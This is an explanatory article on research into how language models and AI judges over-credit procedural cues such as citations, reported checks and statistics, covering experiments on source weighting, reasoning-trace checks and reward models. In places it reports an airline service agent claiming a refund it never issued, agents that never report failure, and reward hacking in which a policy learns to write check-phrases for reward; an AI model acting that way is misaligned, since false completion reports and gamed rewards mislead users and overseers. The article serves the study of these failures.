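# When AI Models and AI Judges Mistake a Followed Procedure for a Correct Result

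## What it means to mistake a followed procedure for a correct result

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask such models to draw conclusions from studies, reports and messages, and developers also use them to grade the work of other models. In both roles, a model can accept a conclusion that is wrong or unsupported by the evidence because the text around it cites a method, names a standard or mentions a check.

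Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, built a case of this kind from a workplace message thread. Four sources disagreed about a customer retention rate. The consensus was near 82%, but one analyst reported 49%, describing a plausible method and giving a 95% confidence interval (a range showing how far sampling chance may have moved the figure) of 48.97% to 49.03%. The scenario's sample of 2,400 cannot yield an interval that narrow. At that size, a 95% interval around 49% is about four percentage points wide, more than sixty times the reported width. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote that the interval was "suspicious" and that "something seems off", but still gave the analysis "significant weight". It estimated 52% to 55%, at least four-fifths of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure.

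The interval is impossible, but retention may still have been 49%. In other cases, the conclusion is plainly false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that acts through software tools. The agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. Advani then had other language models read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and judge whether the agent had done its job. They rated transcripts that ended confidently as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the database.

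### Correctness, validity and procedural cues

A conclusion is *correct* if it is true or, when the task was to do something, if the agent did it. The steps or evidence behind a conclusion are *valid* if they support it. (Logicians use "valid" more narrowly, for arguments whose conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.) The refund message is incorrect. The reasoning in the retention message is invalid, though its conclusion may or may not be true. Both messages contain a *procedural cue*, which is any sign in a text that someone followed a method, such as a citation, a named standard, a reported statistic or a statement that the author checked the work.

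In mathematics, a conclusion can be correct even when the argument for it is invalid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that the other two borrowed. The theorems in those three may still be true, but the error removed the reason to believe them. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases by repairing a proof. Where a repair left the theorem unchanged, the earlier version had reached a correct conclusion through a faulty argument.

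### Judges, rewards and supervision

Many models write out their working before they answer, in a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought. The remark about the suspicious interval comes from one of these traces. An *AI judge* is a language model that grades, ranks or approves another model's output. Some judges give an overall impression, while others use a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often with points attached.

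Researchers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. If another model's score serves as the reward, that model is called the *reward model*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a simple version of this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In one set-up, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the chosen solutions before starting the next round. If the reward model overrated solutions containing a certain phrase, it would pick them more often, and the policy would learn to write the phrase.

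*Outcome supervision* gives a model feedback only on its final answer or end state, while *process supervision* gives feedback on the steps. Uesato and colleagues used grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can compare them with the answer key. To check the steps, the researchers needed human annotators to read each solution and mark the first step that was either false or impossible to build on without undoing it. Developers can use such labels to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each reasoning step.

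The two policies got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the one trained only on final answers and 22.3% for the one trained to imitate human worked solutions. But among problems with a correct final answer, the outcome-trained policy made at least one mistake in its steps in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the imitating one. These last two figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error, and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. Even at 7.9%, checking only the final answer let many faulty solutions through.

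### Four combinations

Whether someone followed a procedure and whether the conclusion is right are separate facts, and all four pairings occur.

| | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure followed** | A student works a sum correctly, step by step | A well-run survey happens to draw an unusual sample |
| **Procedure not followed** | A student makes two slips that cancel out | An agent reports a refund that it never issued |

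The top right cell surprises people most, and it can happen without misconduct or carelessness. By definition, a correctly computed 95% confidence interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. Anyone who runs enough surveys will therefore publish some wrong numbers, even though their methods were correct.

The bottom left cell holds the word problems that reached the right answer through wrong steps. It also holds what *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls corrupt success. The paper examines three models acting as airline and retail service agents in a simulated environment, where a task counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state. An agent can reach that state while skipping an authorisation or telling the customer about a policy that does not exist. Cao and colleagues counted violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes, depending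 on the model and the setting. These figures may be unreliable, because most of the verdicts behind them came from GPT-5 acting as an AI judge, and GPT-5 was also one of the three agents. The researchers read 131 cases by hand and found distinct patterns of violation for each model, as well as flaws in the benchmark, including contradictory reward signals.

An outcome check misses every case in the bottom left cell, and an audit of the procedure misses every case in the top right. A judge that responds to procedural cues is worse off than either because it has inspected neither the end state nor the work, and a confident paragraph can accompany any of the four cells. This leads to *over-crediting*, which means giving a wrong answer or an invalid step a higher score than it deserves. When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the usual measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of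 wrong or empty answers that it accepts.

### What a procedure can promise

Procedures differ in how much they entitle a reader to conclude. If a deduction's premises are true and every step follows, its conclusion must be true. But a single bad step removes that guarantee, which is why one wrong sign could invalidate three manuscripts that looked like complete proofs, and why some mathematicians use software to verify each step.

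Clinical trials, surveys and peer reviews make a true conclusion more likely, but unlike a valid deduction from true premises, they sometimes let errors through. How much they help depends on the sample, the design or the reviewer's diligence. Someone who treats "the trial found it" as settling the matter is mistaking the trial for a deduction.

A model may also report a procedure, with phrases such as "verified against the database", "following the standard protocol" or "I double-checked the calculation". These phrases guarantee nothing by themselves, because a model can write them just as easily after a real check, a botched check or no check at all. They are evidence of a correct result only to the extent that they tend to appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

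### When a procedural cue is fair evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives this a precise form. Write *R* for "the answer is right", *W* for "the answer is wrong" and *C* for "the answer reports a check". Then

P(R | C) = P(C | R) · P(R) / [P(C | R) · P(R) + P(C | W) · P(W)]

where P(R | C) is the probability that an answer is right, given that it reports a check. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones report a check. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are right and 400 of those report a check; 500 are wrong and 200 of those do. That makes 600 reports, 400 of them attached to right answers. A reported check therefore raises the probability of being right from 50% to 67%. Its absence is informative too. Of the 400 answers without a report only 100 are right, which is 25%.

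So in this population, a judge has good reason to give credit for a reported check. Reported checks are twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones (80 to 40), so seeing one doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 1:1 to 2:1. The increase depends only on that ratio, not on how rigorous the report sounds.

If every answer reports a check, the ratio becomes 100 to 100, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and the probability that an answer with a reported check is right returns to 50%. The reported check no longer helps the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge with the old habit still puts the probability at 67%, which over-credits the average answer by 17 percentage points. If its rule was to accept any answer that reports a check, it used to accept 40% of the wrong answers and now accepts all of them, even though neither the judge nor the share of right answers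 has changed. If wrong answers reported checks more often than right ones, the ratio would drop below one and a reported check would be a reason for doubt.

Advani found the end state of this process in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents do chores in simulated personal apps and then write "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail". They recorded 2,602 successes between them and stopped without writing any status in their remaining runs. Advani dropped both designs from the analysis because their reports carried no information about whether the agent had done the task. These agents behaved this way by construction, but training can produce the same behavior. If a reward model rewards reported checks, the policy learns to report them. This is an instance of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while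 harming, what the reward was meant to measure.

The 67% figure also depends on the judge knowing only whether the answer reports a check. Judges can often see more. If a judge can see and follow the calculation, a statement that someone checked it adds little, and that statement should not rescue a calculation that is visibly broken. This is what went wrong in the retention thread. Pradhan and Goley accept that a model may reasonably give weight to a source that describes a valid method, but they fault the failure to compare the reported numbers with that method. They think an impossible statistic should carry no more weight than a missing one. One could argue that it should carry less, since an interval that no such study could produce suggests a typo at best and fabrication at worst.

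The aim is *selective discernment*, which means trusting invalid work less without trusting valid work less by the same amount. A judge that ignored procedural cues would make no use of the difference between 67% and 25% in the original population. Distrusting everything that mentions a method doesn't help much either.

### Two designs that expose the error

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a judge has rewarded good work or the appearance of good work, because careful people tend both to check their work and to say that they checked it. Experimenters separate the two by varying one while holding the other constant.

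In one design, the experimenter takes an answer of known quality and adds or removes a cue, such as a citation, a job title or a sentence about verification, without changing the substance. If the judge's score changes, the cue caused the change. That change isn't necessarily an error, because the arithmetic above shows that some cues deserve some credit. It is most clearly an error when the added cue carries no information and the judge has everything it needs to assess the answer directly.

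In the other design, the experimenter starts from sound work and plants a flaw, leaving the vocabulary, layout and tone intact. A judge that assesses the substance should lower its score. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs? (2026)* applies this design to reference solutions and marking schemes for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, a program draws a target grade at random and inserts subtle errors that lower the solution to that grade. People then verified the 48 faulty solutions this produced. Because the errors are deliberate, the experimenters know where marks should come off before any judge sees the proof.

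Pradhan and Goley used both designs in one experiment. They presented the same dissenting claim alone, with a description of a method, with that description and valid statistics, and with that description and impossible statistics. The impossible interval moved the models' estimates toward the claim about as much as the valid one did.

The models might have failed simply because they could not recognise the flaw. To test this, Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the impossible retention interval in at least 95% of trials, so they had the ability but did not use it when the claim appeared among other sources. The planted flaw in a marketing scenario takes specialist knowledge to see, and the best model caught it in only 23% of trials, so a lack of knowledge is still enough to explain the failures there.

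### The same error in people

Psychologists had run such experiments on human readers well before anyone ran them on language models. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which made no sense there. On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it no higher (−1.3 points), while those from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher and those from other fields, such as education, 13.9 points higher. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred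 research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

Weisberg and colleagues had reported something similar in 2008 with irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes and partly repeats their experiments, which combined the two designs. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. They then rated an explanation that was either good or merely restated the finding. Some explanations also included a remark about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry that explained nothing. Novices and students in a neuroscience class rated the bad explanations higher when the remark was included. Experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower for including it.

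In the online replication by Väth and colleagues, with 430 participants, the added neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Participants at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but by a small margin (0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3). Some with years in academic research gave a +2 or +3 to an explanation that only repeated the result.

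## How models weigh claims that cite a method or a source

A model that answers questions from web pages or summarizes a dispute among colleagues has to decide how far to believe each source. An early test found little sign that scholarly features sway models the way they swayed Eriksson's humanities graduates. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and found web pages on each side. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", recorded which answer it gave, then edited the paragraphs and repeated the test. Adding scientific references tended to leave a paragraph's success rate unchanged or lower it, while adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

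Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on its own. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed the models' answers. So a model's rating of a piece of evidence may be a poor guide to how that evidence affects its answers. Later experiments explored this gap in more detail.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with supporting passages of varying quality. Both models stated higher confidence when a passage came from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post, but their accuracy did not always rise with their confidence. In another condition, the models received grade-school mathematics problems with incorrect working that ended in the right answer. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 98.8%, close to the 99.8% it gave after correct working. GPT-4o did better, with its average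 falling from 99.1% after correct working to 83.0%.

### One message in six versions

Neither study checked whether a model compares a source's numbers with the method that supposedly produced them. Pradhan and Goley designed their experiment to test this. The model reads a workplace thread with four estimates of the same quantity, from a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party. The quantity is a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of an infection in a county where officials may close the schools. The model then gives one number.

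Only the analyst's message has six versions. The analyst's figure in the retention threads is either 75% or 49%, and the 75% versions are as follows.

| Version | What the analyst offers in support of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" and nothing else |
| Method only | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing several customer segments |
| Method with valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
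| Method with impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Ill-fitting jargon | A "heteroskedasticity adjustment" and other terms that do not suit the task |
| Ill-fitting jargon with statistics | The same, with a goodness-of-fit figure (R² = 0.89) |

The researchers combined these versions with different patterns of agreement among the sources, with and without disclosed conflicts of interest, and with and without cues to the senior colleague's rank. This produced 2,304 conditions in each domain, and they collected 20 responses to each, using new names every time. They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

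To measure how far the analyst moved an estimate, they used a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. An index of 0 means the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure. In the thread where Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%, the analyst reported 49% and the other sources reported 85%, 82% and 80%, so *c* is 82.3. The midpoint of Sonnet's range gives an index of (53.5 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or about 0.87.

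### What the impossible statistics added

The flaw in the retention message takes one line of arithmetic to find. If 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

or about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 73.3% to 76.7%, which makes it roughly 3.5 points wide. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an honest interval that narrow would need about eight million customers.

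Pradhan and Goley looked at threads in which the analyst disagreed with all three other sources. The analyst gained considerable influence by describing a plausible method, and more by adding valid statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. For illustration, if the index were 0.50 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.57 with impossible ones. By the researchers' standard, it should be 0.50 or lower.

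The 74% is an average over three domains with very different results. The researchers also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources, where 25% would mean equal weight. In the retention threads, the analyst's share with Sonnet 4.5 was 44% with the method alone, 66% with valid statistics and 44% with impossible ones. The corresponding shares were 60%, 72% and 60% with Opus 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% with GPT 5.4. On this measure, the impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on any of the three models, which comes close to meeting the researchers' standard. In the public-health threads, the analyst had more influence on all three models with the flawed statistic than with the valid one. With Opus 4.5, for example, the share rose from 75% to 84%.

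Opus 4.5 reacted more strongly to the retention flaw when the researchers asked it to name the most credible source instead of estimating a number. It chose the analyst 94% of the time when the analyst cited only a method, 98% when the analyst added valid statistics, and 52% when the added statistics were impossible. It named the analyst with the impossible interval 31% of the time when asked for the least trustworthy source. In the other two domains, it chose the analyst with the flawed statistics as the most credible source every time.

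The flaws in those two domains are subtler, and it is debatable whether their statistics are impossible. The advertising experiment covers 14 regions. If seven saw the campaign, there are 3,432 ways to choose the seven. A permutation test counts how many of those choices would give a result at least as extreme as the real one, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003, but nothing in the message indicates that the analyst used a permutation test, and other tests can give smaller p-values.

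In the public-health message, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. According to Pradhan and Goley, noise in the two measurements should cap the correlation at about 0.75, yet they put the highest published value at about 0.87. Since published studies have exceeded the cap, 0.97 is implausible but not impossible. Only the retention message contains a simple arithmetic contradiction, and the strongest models gave that message less than full credit.

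### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

When the models reviewed the analyst's message on its own, they caught the retention flaw but mostly missed the advertising one. Opus 4.5 named the public-health correlation as a problem in 96% of reviews and Sonnet 4.5 in 97%, but GPT 5.4 did so in only 20%.

The public-health threads are therefore the clearest evidence that models can recognise a flaw in a claim and still give the claim full credit. The two Claude models almost always objected to the correlation in a review, but in a thread it increased the analyst's influence. GPT 5.4 usually missed the flaw, which is enough to explain its behaviour in the same threads.

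The reviews are an imperfect measure of ability because, under the reviewing prompt, all six models also criticised every valid claim. A reviewer that objects to everything has a good chance of including the right objection somewhere. The high detection rates show that the models had the relevant knowledge, but not that they could have picked out the bad message from a mix of good and bad ones.

The reasoning traces, which were available for every model except GPT 5.4, show how often the models raised doubts without prompting. The five models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of traces from the retention threads, and questioned the statistic in at most 6% of traces in the other two domains. When they questioned the retention interval, they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases. Qwen3 called the interval "almost too precise" and then proceeded as if it were correct.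 In one public-health thread, Opus 4.5 suggested that the 0.97 might reflect overfitting, meaning a model tuned too closely to its own data, but later cited the same number as a reason to trust the analyst.

An AI judge, Haiku 4.5, sorted these traces. In 19 of 100 sampled traces, it disagreed with a human annotator about whether the trace questioned the statistic, so the rates are approximate. Not every endorsement is a mistake, because the analyst's figure may be right even if the interval is wrong, and nobody else in the thread describes a method. The Opus trace is harder to defend because Opus used the suspect number as support.

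Turning on reasoning did not solve the problem for the three Claude models and Qwen3, which can run with or without a reasoning trace. In both modes, their average response to impossible statistics was close to their average response to valid ones.

### Evidence from inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also looked at the internal activations of Qwen3 and OLMo, the numbers a network computes at each of its layers. They fitted probes, which are simple statistical rules that use these activations to predict which kind of message the model has just read. They fitted each probe in one domain and tested it in another so that it couldn't succeed by memorising particular words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

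Probes for distinguishing suitable methods from ill-fitting jargon scored 0.83 on average in Qwen3 and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the statistics probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that reading the message among other sources suppresses the information about whether the numbers are valid.

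Another of their results limits that conclusion. In OLMo, a probe fitted and tested only on retention threads distinguished valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. Some trace of the difference therefore survives in the full thread, although the probe may be responding to the extra decimal places. The three flaws (a narrow interval, a tiny p-value and a high correlation) also look quite different in the text. A probe that fails to transfer from one to another shows that the model has no general signal for "these numbers are invalid", but the model may still represent each flaw separately.

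To test whether the description of the method drives the estimate, the researchers used causal tracing on Qwen3. They scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's supporting text, which changed the estimate. Then they restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. The estimate recovered in nearly the same way whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The tracing also showed that the supporting text mattered a lot when the analyst stood alone, and hardly at all when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

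This supports the behavioural result, but only for a narrow situation. The researchers made the model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, and tracked only the first digit of its answer. They repeated the tracing in OLMo only for the retention threads. Qwen3 was also among the models least influenced by the analyst, so its internal workings may be a poor guide to those of the Claude models.

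OLMo's developers have published versions from several stages of its training, so the researchers could check when the weakness appears. It was already present at the earliest stage they tested, when the model had only learned to imitate example answers. At that stage, the index was 0.44 higher for a suitable method than for ill-fitting jargon, and this gap grew to 0.61 by the end of training. The gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

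### What prompts can change

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. The first asked the model to evaluate all sources critically, which made little difference. The second asked it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as intervals too narrow for the sample, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. They call the checklist unrealistic because its writer has to know the flaws in advance, and conclude that no prompt produced selective discernment.

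Their own numbers are more encouraging. The table shows how the checklist changed the index when the analyst stood alone.

| Model | Change for impossible statistics | Change for valid statistics | Growth in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
| GPT 5.4 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.45 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 | +0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.12 | +0.24 | 0.12 |
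| OLMo 3.1 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.05 |

The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. With Opus 4.5, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. With GPT 5.4, trust in valid statistics hardly fell.

The disagreement is over what counts as a successful prompt. Pradhan and Goley require a prompt to lower trust in impossible statistics without lowering trust in valid ones, and Opus 4.5, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 all fail that standard. All three pass if selective discernment only means that trust falls more for invalid work than for valid work, with Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.4 the clearest cases. The researchers call the effect "blanket skepticism", but that doesn't describe Qwen3 or OLMo either, since both came to trust the analyst more in general.

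The simpler instruction to verify the statistics didn't name any flaw, but it helped one model, Opus 4.5. It lowered that model's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's index about equally for both, by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones.

### Track records

A source's past accuracy is a better reason to trust it than its vocabulary. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models use past accuracy in scenarios where two sources make conflicting reports. Later checks had confirmed seven of the last eight reports from one source, but only four of eight from the other. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model switched which source it believed.

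The sources' records should affect which one a model believes. If one of the two reports must be right and past accuracy is a fair guide, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the source with the better record. The other source is right half the time, so its report doesn't change the odds. A model that always chose the more likely answer would switch sources whenever their records were swapped.

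Most of the models could identify which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B did so 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records changed its choices by 0 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and swapping the records changed its choices by 100 points. The change was 6 points for GPT-5.4, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 for Grok 4.3 and 88 for Kimi-K2.6.

Some models that ignored track records responded to things that should not matter. Swapping the records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by less than 1 point, but changing the order of the reports moved them by 44 points. GPT-5.4's choices, by contrast, depended strongly on whether two reports came from separate observations or repeated the same one, which is a sound reason to weigh them differently.

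Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the information they had. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of track records in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Arranging those facts in a structured list and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. Qwen3.6-27B ended up at 65. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to track records under any version of the prompt, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports were independent.

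Like the checklist experiment, these results suggest that a model may need an explicit instruction before it acts on something it can already recognise. Not all models seem to have this problem, since GPT-6 Sol needed no such instruction with track records. These scenarios contain no invalid statistics, so they don't test whether it would also discount an impossible interval.

### Genuine experimental results

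*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses published biological data rather than artificial threads and scenarios like those above. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment they don't show the model.

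On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary results, and changed them little after inconclusive ones, but the changes were the wrong size. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's stated odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope that equals 1 when the changes are the right size and falls below 1 when they are too large.

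Every model had a slope below 1, meaning that it overreacted. The lowest slope was 0.13, for an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without a reasoning trace. If this model moves from 50% to 80% after reading a result, its odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. At a slope of 0.13, the justified factor is about 4^0.13, or 1.2, which would take it only to about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less.

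The frontier models' probabilities also scored poorly overall. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and neither frontier model did significantly better, even though both tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones. The comparison is a little harsh because the researchers had balanced the data so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, whereas a lower starting probability might be reasonable for guesses about a drug and a gene. Telling the models to start from 50% improved the match between their probabilities and the outcomes only modestly, and it made their rankings worse. The slope avoids this objection because it compares changes in probability rather than starting points.

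Igoe and colleagues then trained the open model with a reward, based on the Brier score, that is highest on average when the stated probability matches the real one. The slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89. Training can therefore reduce overreaction to evidence, at least where the trainers know which hypotheses are true.

### Why deference to authority does not explain the results

Several results show that models don't simply defer to whatever sounds authoritative. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, cues to the senior colleague's rank had no measurable effect on the analyst's influence. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.45 for adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare claim.

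The models also gave little weight to ill-fitting jargon. In the retention threads, an analyst who used it had only a slightly larger share of influence than one who made a bare claim. OLMo was a partial exception. The jargon rarely moved its estimates far, but when asked to choose the most credible source, it picked the analyst with the jargon and statistics 78% of the time. The jargon messages replace the whole description of the method, including details such as where the data came from, so the models may have responded to the absence of those details rather than to the terms being wrong for the task.

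Citations are a more familiar sign of authority. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a benchmark of 220,564 prompts called AuthorityBench. They paired true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations, and compared seven models' responses with their responses to the same claims without citations. (How AI judges treat citations in the answers they grade is a separate matter.)

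Their main measure is a "hallucination rate", the share of non-refusal responses that another language model, Qwen3-8B, labels as hallucinated when given the claim's truth value. The yes-or-no label doesn't record whether the response denied a true claim, accepted a false one or invented a detail.

All seven models had their highest rates on true claims with fabricated citations. The increase over true claims without a citation ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models. Khurana and colleagues interpret this as models denying facts under pressure from an apparent authority.

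Fabricated citations seem to make some models more suspicious of a claim, although yes-or-no labels are not enough to confirm this. With fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32% to 47% on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT 5.4 mini showed the same pattern. Deference to citations would have the reverse effect, because a model that accepted more claims of both kinds would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. In two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations raised the error rate on both kinds of claim, so neither suspicion nor deference explains the results for all seven models.

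Models would often have had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. The mismatch was worst in general knowledge, where the researchers had no suitable academic sources and took even the "real" citations from the other three fields. General knowledge also had the highest rates. A model that doubts a fact about a film because the citation names a medical journal is wrong about the film, even though it has correctly noticed that the citation doesn't fit the claim.

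The prestige of the venue made almost no difference. Rates varied by at most 3.7 points across four tiers of journals and other outlets, and they didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The region suggested by the author's surname had no reliable effect either. Whether the citation suited the claim could matter much more, especially in law. DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 7% when legal claims came with legal citations and 36% when the citations came from other fields.

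## How models treat their own checking

The claims in those experiments came from other people, but a model also reads procedural cues that it wrote itself. Reasoning traces contain many phrases such as "wait, let me double-check", and these are in the model's context when it writes its final answer. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus gave wrong solutions to simple problems while saying it had double-checked them and found "no mistakes in the reasoning". Later models write much longer checks, and researchers have since measured how often those checks change anything.

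### How often a check changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line in the traces that reached an answer to the problem, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers treated the text after the first answer as reflection and used a program to compare each successive answer with the answer key.

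More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer they started from, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the output, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

If most first answers are right, even a perfect check will confirm most of them, so a high confirmation rate isn't a fault in itself. The gain in accuracy is a better measure of the checks' quality. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time, a gain of 3.5 percentage points means that reflection corrected a net 14% of the wrong ones. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would have more errors to find.

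This method misses any check that a model makes before it reaches its first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to find where four models rechecked an intermediate result. Roughly 85% to 95% of these rechecks found no error and changed nothing. Long and colleagues then built a system that predicts from past cases which rechecks will be pointless and interrupts them. It shortened the output by up to 20% without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

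A cruder method, blocking the word "wait" whenever a model gives it only a low probability, also works. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used it to shorten the output of five models by 8% to 19% with almost no change in accuracy. Kang and colleagues cut reflection more aggressively by stopping traces soon after a plausible answer appeared. This removed 24.5% of the reasoning text but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

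### Steps with almost no effect on the answer

A check that confirms an answer may still contribute to it, for example by keeping the model from abandoning a right answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested whether models use individual steps. They cut the trace off just after a step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model assigned to its original answer. They then made small random changes to the numbers in that step and repeated the measurement.

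They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The second version is necessary because an intact trace often contains the same information elsewhere, which can hide the effect of a single step. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|E₁| + |E₂|)

Each E is the probability of the original answer with the step as written, minus its probability with the step altered. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the intact trace and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the altered trace, the two E values are 0.02 and 0.10, and the score is their average, ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06.

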